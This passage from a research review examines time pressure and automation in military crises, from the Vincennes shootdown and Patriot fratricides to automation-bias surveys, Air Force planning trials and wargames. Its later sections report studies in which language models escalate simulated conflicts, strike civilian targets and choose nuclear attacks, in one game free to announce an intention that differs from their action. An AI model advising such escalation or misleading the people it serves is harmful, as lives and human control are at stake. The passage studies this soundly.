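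The crew's first error came from misleading data. About three minutes after detection, an operator picked up a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and reported a possible F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the joint civil and military airfield the airliner had just left, because the operator's equipment did not follow moving aircraft automatically and was probably still set to the airfield's range. A minute later, another officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to show he had heard, but the aircraft remained labeled as an F-14.

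The second error was a petty officer's repeated report, eventually shouted, that the airliner was descending. In the recorded data, it climbed the whole way and was above 12,000 feet in the last minute. The officer who relayed the report to the captain could have read the true altitude on the console in front of him. A navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are sure an attack is coming reject data that do not fit.

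The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more mechanical explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The investigation's timeline partly supports this. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up track 4474 and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew later remembered a similar speed for the airliner, which was much slower. But the aircraft on track 4474 was at 11,900 feet, and several witnesses remembered the airliner at 7,800. Confusion over the number may explain some of the false reports, but not all of them.

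More time might not have prevented the shootdown. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Waiting gained him roughly a minute and a half, during which the false reports of descent came in. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same few minutes and judged the aircraft harmless, though his ship was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not flying towards it. The investigation's reviewers disagreed about how much the height mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. The ship's large screens could not show height in real time. Crowe did want them to indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would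 have let the crew check at a glance.

### The Patriot batteries and flight 752

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, and both crew members died. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot software had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to receive a wider picture of the air traffic. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

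On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, a false missile track appeared and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, without intending to fire. But the system was in automatic mode and launched. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later counted about 41,000 allied sorties in the war and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. Because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, the false-alarm arithmetic in the previous section implies that a missile warning deserved considerable suspicion.

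Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq. An Iranian air-defence unit expecting retaliation shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner's direction was off by more than 100 degrees. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message didn't get through. The operator fired without the required permission about 20 seconds later, which was about 45 seconds after first seeing the target. A Revolutionary Guards general had earlier said that the operator had only ten seconds to decide. Canadian investigators found no evidence of a planned attack, but faulted Iran for leaving its airspace open. Iran's leaders had hours to close it, and the operator would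 not have faced the decision if they had.

| Case | Wrong data | Wrong reading or action | Time to decide | Would waiting have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Military transponder code, probably from another aircraft | Crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending | About 4 minutes, under 1 at the end | Only if someone had checked the height |
| Tornado | Software classified a jet as a missile | Crew accepted the label | About 1 minute | Probably |
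| F/A-18 | False missile track | Officer readied launchers that were in automatic mode | Nobody decided to fire | Only before the order |
| Flight 752 | Misaligned radar | Operator took an airliner for a threat | About 45 seconds | Probably, if the message had got through |

Bad data reached the crew in every case, so shortage of time was never the only cause. The shortage kept the error from being corrected. The Tornado shootdown is the clearest example, because the correction would have arrived without anyone looking for it. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available from the beginning, so more time would have helped only if it had changed what the officers looked at. Laboratory studies of automation bias can separate these effects better than inquiries can.

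### The flash crash

Unlike the cases above, the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 involved automated systems reacting to each other, as in the imagined flash war. It is the best-documented example of such interaction. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them with each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Futures prices fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

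At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped futures trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, although the first program went on selling for several minutes. The pause was too short for a person to work out what was happening, but it let new buy orders arrive. The regulators credited it with easing the selling pressure, though a single case is limited evidence. The exchange disputed their emphasis on the large seller. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders.

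Many trading firms' systems had also paused, independently of one another, while staff checked whether the prices were real. These pauses made the crash worse because buyers disappeared as the firms withdrew, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

A government in a crisis is in the same position as one of those firms. If it stops its drones while its rival's keep firing, it may lose them, and nobody can cancel the first shots afterwards. Cheap shares attract buyers, who push the price back up, but a destroyed radar gives neither side a reason to return to where it was. The crash is good evidence that programs can jointly produce a result nobody ordered, but much weaker evidence that a short pause would stop a war, because the pause in trading depended on a referee, and states do not have one.

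### How often this happens

Past cases cannot show how often such decisions go wrong, because inquiries follow disasters and alarming near misses. In one week of July 1988, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area of Oman's control centre, near where the Vincennes was operating. Nobody investigated the times a crew looked at one of these flights and was right to wait. Restraint could also be dangerous. A month before the shootdown, another US warship ordered a British Airways flight to turn, and the turn nearly caused a collision.

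NORAD's alarms come closest to being fully counted. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms (the falling rocket, the test scenario, a Soviet training launch and the faulty chip) reached the second level. None led to a nuclear launch. If the 147 had been independent trials, zero launches would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true launch rate of up to 2% per event. For the four serious alarms, the same calculation gives an upper limit above 50%. The record is reassuring about how officers handled ordinary anomalies, but it provides almost no evidence about how they would handle rare, convincing ones.

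The number of false alarms also depends on how they are defined. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told President Carter that there had been seven since 1960. NORAD told the senators that computer or communications equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no record of these faults before June 1980.

How well these cases apply to AI is also uncertain. The 1980 error was easy to recognise because the random twos on the screen did not look like an attack plan. Podvig asks what would happen if the screen instead showed an assessment from a sophisticated algorithm. An officer could still call NORAD, but the call would help little if nobody there knew how the algorithm had reached its answer. The false attack in 1979 was coherent because engineers had designed it to resemble a real one. Officers exposed it by checking satellites and radars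 that the test scenario had not affected.

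## Experiments and wargames with people

Experimenters can give thousands of people the same advice from a machine, make some of it wrong on purpose and count how many follow it, which accident investigators cannot do. This is easy with a survey but very hard with a war cabinet, so the studies with the most participants tend to involve the simplest decisions.

### Who follows wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), the largest military test of automation bias, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell pictures of friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds. In most of the timed rounds, they gave an answer, saw a recommendation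 from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The experiment randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners distrust AI slightly, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closer to trusting it the right amount. Confidence also mattered, as people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on an AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

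But switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone that unsure could reasonably defer to an adviser described as extensively tested. The curve is therefore better evidence of who deferred to AI than of who deferred too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

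Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates of being misled were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. In support, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the matched public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. But West Point also selects its students, and the cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and AI tools were more familiar by then. In the adjusted analysis, a person's background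 in AI did not predict mistakes, so any benefit from the cadets' education probably didn't come from the kind of AI knowledge the survey measured. Randomly assigning some cadets to a course on AI before the test would be a much better way to learn whether training helps.

The evidence on people who trusted the machine too little is weaker. Ignoring correct information can be as deadly as trusting a machine too much, as it was on the USS Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would mean that training made no difference to this error.

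However, those figures probably include many people who had nothing to correct. According to the paper, the figures cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516. For the public, the expected total is 1,560 and the paper counts 1,592. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, the AI should have contradicted the participant in only about half of these trials. The count of people "rejecting" correct advice therefore most likely includes those who had already given the correct answer and kept it. The count of people misled by wrong advice is not affected, because it includes only people who changed their answer.

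Neither study isolates the effect of time pressure. Participants had ten seconds to identify an aircraft, or seven in the harder rounds, and in the original survey they changed their answers on an AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid one of the aircraft's features completely and always came last, so the extra switching could have come from the shorter time limit, the hidden feature or tiredness. There was also no comparison group that received advice without a time limit.

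Real operators might also trust a machine more than these participants did. The AI in the experiment was right only about half the time, whereas an officer may have used a tool for months and rarely seen it fail. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. The participants also had little reason to worry about mistakes, since the cadets earned a bonus of 0.1% of their course points for finishing the survey, whatever they answered.

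### Faster plans, and how many of them work

Choosing how to strike a target takes longer than recognizing an aircraft, and AI could save more time on that choice. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Military staff and software had to produce courses of action, which are plans that match aircraft, weapons and supporting forces to a problem. Companies and Air Force programmers built many of the tools in about two weeks.

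| Trial | Speed without AI | Speed with AI | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Not stated | Seven times faster | Software errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | On par with people; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Best tool 97% workable; people 48% |

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports the results of DASH-1. A mixed US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. With AI, they made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since everyone used the AI second. If half the teams had used it first, the Air Force could have separated the effect of AI from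 the effect of practice.

Accounts of DASH-2 seem to disagree about the quality of the software's plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Major General Robert Claude warned that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. But the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people.

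Both accounts can be true if people also produced many bad plans. In DASH-3, evaluators judged only 48% of the human plans workable, so matching people may not be much of an achievement. The Air Force also reported that 70% of one tool's recommendations in DASH-2 were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Even if such a fault is easy to fix afterwards, the tool can still produce bad plans until someone fixes it.

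*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports the large gap in quality in DASH-3. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools. The company behind that tool had put a lot of work into preparing the data, standardizing the spreadsheets and translating the written briefing into a form the software could use, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

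Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the organizers deliberately put the human participants under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems to solve in an hour. One of them had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The Air Force therefore compared the best software, given carefully prepared data, with people working outside their normal training. An experienced staff planning a familiar strike might do much better than 48%.

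The 97% is also not evidence that the software had overcome its earlier problem with weather. Organizers could not fully simulate weather in DASH-3, so they introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Each trial used different problems, so comparing the figures cannot establish whether quality improved from one trial to the next.

The time saved in practice depends on how people check the plans. Breaking Defense calculated that the software in DASH-2 was 400 times faster per plan. But if an officer needs a minute to check each plan, producing and checking ten machine plans takes just over ten minutes, compared with 19 minutes for three human plans, which makes the whole process less than twice as fast. If the officer stops at the first workable plan, and 70% of them are workable, the process takes only about a minute and a half on average. The officer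 also has to recognize a bad plan, which is difficult when the errors are subtle.

AI tools can produce more solutions than people have time to check. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At a minute per solution, one person would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output. According to DefenseScoop, the tools could rank their solutions, so an officer might check only those near the top. That would save time, but which solutions the officer checked would depend partly on the software being checked.

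Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for turning a problem into an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force has continued the trials in 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes one that used several tools together, and Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes another in which a member of the Space Force led a joint crew.

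The DASH trials are good evidence that software can draft tactical plans much faster than people, and some evidence that the plans can be as good. But workability is a poor guide to a plan's risk of escalation, because a quick, workable plan can still be needlessly provocative.

### Wargames with a rival

Researchers studying escalation need an opponent who can react, or at least appear to. Wargames provide one, but each game takes hours and needs many experts, so researchers can run far fewer repetitions than in a survey.

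In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, describe a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems, which suggests that leaders in a crisis might loosen control of their machines to make a threat. Wong and colleagues also thought machines might be worse than people at recognizing signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

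The game shows how such a sequence could happen, but not how likely it is. The designers had to decide how the imaginary machines behaved, so part of the result may reflect their expectations. RAND also had no matching game with slower systems, so it can't rule out that the players would have escalated anyway.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Futures Lab at CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes two exercises held in early 2023 with 29 players. The players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience, advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. Organizers compared two randomly assigned groups of players, whose briefings were almost identical. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other was told that these were unknown.

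Purple's moves followed a script, so it escalated no matter what the players did. In the first round, players chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. The second round began with missile strikes on Orange that also killed four Green advisers. By the third, Purple had attacked Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases and was threatening to use nuclear weapons.

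Most comparisons between the groups showed no statistically significant difference. The groups chose similar mixes of responses in the first round, picked broadly similar military targets later, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation about the same. The exception was the third round, when the group that did not know Purple's capabilities chose a more aggressive conventional response. Its members argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning striking hard to make the rival stop.

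The discussions suggest that players saw value in slowing down. Those who knew about Purple's AI talked about attacking the systems that supported its decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Those who did not know wanted more diplomatic contact and were willing to slow operations to allow it. They also wanted more surveillance but worried that Purple might see it as a threat and deploy forces in response.

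The sample is too small to support CSIS's conclusion that the results run counter to claims that AI leads rivals into inadvertent escalation. With about 15 players per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly as large as 25% versus 75%. A new technology could therefore make leaders considerably more aggressive without producing a statistically significant result. Players in the same group also discussed their choices, so their answers were not fully independent.

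The one positive result also needs caution, because CSIS reports about six main comparisons. If AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. CSIS calls for more observations and more players from outside the United States.

A more basic problem with using these games as evidence about speed is that the players did not use AI, and both groups faced the same scripted events. CSIS introduces the research by asking what the Cuban Missile Crisis would look like "at machine speed", but the experiment varied what people knew about a rival's technology. It is therefore evidence about the fear of an unknown capability, which could make a leader hurry even if the rival's systems turned out to be slow.

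Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied a similar fear in larger crisis games. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), which she wrote with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports results from 580 players, who formed teams acting as the cabinet of an imaginary state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Some learned that their own NC3 was vulnerable.

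The vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, which counts against the simplest version of the theory that fear leads to preemption. But vulnerability encouraged teams to give subordinates advance authority to launch, or to automate the launch. Horowitz described a similar danger, in which anxious planners adopt riskier arrangements before anyone makes a mistake. Schneider and colleagues were more worried about the teams with the cyber weapon, because confidence in it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

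These games involved cyber weapons rather than AI, so applying the results to AI means assuming that leaders would react to both in the same way. Schneider later helped run a game in which 214 national security experts responded to a crisis over Taiwan. Researchers compared the experts' choices with those of language models.

### Giving up time on purpose

A leader might choose to have less time in a crisis, although most of the arguments so far treat the shortage as something that happens to a government. If a state's nuclear weapons will launch automatically once an enemy crosses a line, the leader no longer has to persuade the enemy that a human would give the order.

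In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether automating the launch decision makes nuclear threats more convincing. They surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the British public about an imaginary crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats. Automated threats could be more credible than threats that left the launch decision to people, and could make respondents more willing to back down.

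This complicates the reassuring argument that leaders will not automate nuclear weapons because they want to control them. Leaders also value threats that the other side believes, and may give up some control to make them. The RAND players who gave their weapons more autonomy to show resolve made a similar trade. Such a threat may end the crisis without a shot, but if it fails or a sensor makes a mistake, there is no time left to change course.

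The survey cannot show how often leaders would make that trade. Respondents judged someone else's threat on paper, without having to deal with an alarm, an angry ally or a rival that had made its own automated threat. They also had to accept that the system existed and worked as described. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince other governments of this, and they might suspect that a person could still switch the system off. Still, because serving politicians took part, the result is more relevant than a survey of the public alone.

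### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates time pressure as a cause of escalation. The aircraft surveys changed the time limit and the difficulty of the picture together, and they measured identification rather than the use of force. The DASH trials timed planning but did not test whether a shorter deadline led commanders to choose more dangerous plans. The wargames either varied information and weapons or had no comparison group.

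A direct test would give all teams the same crisis and information, then randomly allow some of them 15 minutes to respond and others an hour. Half the teams at each time limit would have an AI assistant. Researchers could then see whether the shorter limit made escalation more likely, and whether the assistant reduced or increased that effect. They would also need to record how teams used their time, since a team could spend the extra 45 minutes checking a warning or just arguing for its first idea.

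This would be expensive because it would take many players. Suppose 20% of teams escalate when they have an hour and 40% escalate under the shorter limit. Researchers would need about 80 teams at each time limit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five people per team, that is about 800 players, compared with 580 in Schneider's study. Testing whether AI changes the effect of the time limit would take considerably more players.

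## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

Researchers who use language models as players do not have to recruit hundreds of people. They can run the same crisis many times, change one sentence of the briefing and read what the model wrote before each move. The results show how a particular model behaves under particular instructions, which is useful to know if armed forces use such models, but they provide little evidence of how people would behave.

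### The 2024 studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set up games with eight imaginary countries, using a single model to run all eight in each game. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and on each turn the countries chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear attack.

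Every model escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14-day simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4-Base in about 7%.

The scores are harder to interpret than these counts because they depend on both how many actions a country took and how violent those actions were. In the scenario without an opening conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 with no violent acts. Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.4 despite about six violent acts per game, because it took roughly a third as many actions. The study had no human players, and Rivera and colleagues rely on earlier wargames for their claim that people tend to be more cautious in similar games.

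*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) directly compared language models with 214 national security experts, using the Taiwan game from the previous section. The experts formed 48 teams advising the US president on a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine.

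In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let a new AI weapon pick targets. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models "can be more aggressive" than people. *AI Arms and Influence* later described them as "significantly more aggressive", which overstates the result.

The 2025 study *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reports 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.5 such strikes per game and Gemini 0.9. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

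### Payne's nuclear tournament

The most detailed evidence on deadlines comes from *AI Arms and Influence*, in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

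Each turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assessed the situation, its rival's credibility and its own ability to forecast. In the second phase, it predicted the rival's next move. In the decision phase, it announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides moved simultaneously.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne numbered these from −95 to 1000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that raised them by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

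Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. Each of the other 12 had to end by a deadline between turns 12 and 20, and the models had this information.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: games won | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: games won | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: games won | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2: median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |

*(Wins exclude the games models played against themselves.)*

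GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%. The peak is the highest level a model reached in a game. At level 175, a state moves tactical nuclear weapons forward. A level of 900 falls between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning.

The deadline had much less effect on how the other two models played. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline. Averaged over all turns, GPT-5.2's action level rose from 78 to 200 with a deadline, while Claude's rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. The deadline thus made GPT-5.2 about as aggressive as its rivals. Claude lost partly because it did not predict this change. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game it was close to winning, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

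No model chose any of the eight concessions, which included purely symbolic gestures of restraint. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. The scoring partly explains this, because the side that chose the higher step gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. The experiment had no human players, so it is unclear whether people would have conceded more under the same rules.

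Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The accident rule caused the other two cases, both involving GPT-5.2, although some of the paper's footnotes say that the model chose it. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and multiple tactical strikes (725) in the other. The accidents also inflate its median peak. If the model went no higher earlier in those games, its median based on chosen levels would be about 790, still far above 175.

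### What the 95% counts

Press coverage and later papers often cite a figure of 95% from this study, but the paper gives it two meanings. One passage says that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of games. Another says that 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use". King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first meaning in its headline and quotes Payne using the second.

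Both counts can be correct, since 95% is 20 of 21 games in either case. But the second covers every action numbered 450 or higher, which includes threatening to destroy cities (850) and issuing a final warning (950) as well as nuclear strikes. It therefore shows that at least one side reached at least the level of a limited nuclear strike in 20 games, but does not establish that a nuclear weapon went off in all of them.

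### Did the deadline cause the change?

With so few games, a swing in GPT-5.2's win rate at least as lopsided as the one observed would occur about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference. The change in escalation is much clearer. GPT-5.2's peak escalation level was at most 450 in all five games without a deadline, including the one against itself, and at least 450 in all eight games with one.

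Something other than the deadline could explain this, because Payne used different scenarios for the runs with and without deadlines. In one deadline scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat could mean execution for the country's leaders. The scenarios without deadlines were about alliances and global standing. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

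Two observations suggest that the deadline did matter. In one deadline scenario, a contest over mining rights, the loser faced economic and technological decline, and GPT-5.2 still reached 450 in one game and 725 in the other. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated even though the prompt urged it to strike. These rounds are close to the right comparison for testing the deadline's effect, but Payne does not report how many there were, and they are not in the list of 21 games.

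Even if the deadline was the cause, these games did not test what happens when a decision-maker has less time to think. Payne counted deadlines in turns, and the models went through the same three phases on the last turn as on the first. The deadline limited the number of chances to act, so it was more like an ultimatum that expires on Friday than a missile that lands in ten minutes.

The last turn of a game also differs from any moment in a real crisis, where a government has to live with the consequences of its decisions. A player that is behind on the last turn can use nuclear weapons without facing retaliation. In the mining game, GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear strike partly on the grounds that "there is no future turn to recover".

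### Games in which the models held back

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, simulated a military crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson expected the players to escalate, but at first they did not. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only in the third version, in which that side had explicit instructions to settle the dispute on its own terms.

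League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not name the model. They suggest that escalation may come from a game's goals rather than from the models, but they accept that their games cannot settle this. Their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the freedom to write moves, so either difference could explain the restraint. They estimate that a few hundred runs with one model could separate the effects of the two.

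Two other studies help narrow this down because they also tested GPT-5.2. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a named country should do in 76 escalation scenarios, with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the final move in an imaginary board game. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, that a nuclear launch would win immediately and that the enemy could not retaliate.

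| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options for a country | Use in under 2% of answers |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | Lead a state in a contest for territory | Level 450 or above in 1 of 5 games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, deadline | The same, with a known last turn | Level 450 or above in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Advise a player to win against an unarmed rival | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

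The rows use different measures. A model that used nuclear weapons in 1% of its decisions would, if those decisions were independent, do so at least once in about 14% of 15-turn games. This explains some, but not most, of the gap between the first and third rows. The same model can apparently go from almost never recommending nuclear use to almost always recommending it, depending on the situation and what counts as success. That fits League and Dawson's suggestion about goals.

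Launch rates also differ between models. In Touchent's game, with English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing and in none when its side was level or ahead. GPT-5.2 launched in every run in all three situations.

There is less evidence that menus are the cause. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Across all the nuclear topics in the benchmark, the models proposed their own action 40 times, and in 28 cases at least one reviewer matched it to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12 proposals, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. A menu may therefore push models slightly towards force, but this small check gives no sign of an effect large enough to explain Payne's results.

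These studies include some newer models than Payne's study does, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those are no longer their makers' latest either. Because models differ so much, the percentages should not be applied to later models without new tests.

### Does more reasoning make a model more cautious?

The evidence does not show that longer reasoning generally makes models more careful, even if more time to think helps people avoid mistakes. Lamparth and colleagues had models write out a discussion among the imaginary team members before choosing. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human experts. But the team members rarely disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

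Touchent found a larger effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the model's side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs. An instruction to write all its analysis in English raised this to 93%. With an instruction to write it in Japanese instead, and the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. Both instructions required written reasoning, so the amount of reasoning cannot explain the difference.

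What a model is prompted to reason about also affects how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered the average escalation score by 8%. Telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before each move lowered the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making the model's output less random lowered it by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. However, they did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, and a model that reliably follows instructions to stay calm may be just as reliable in following instructions to win.

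### When the model advises a person

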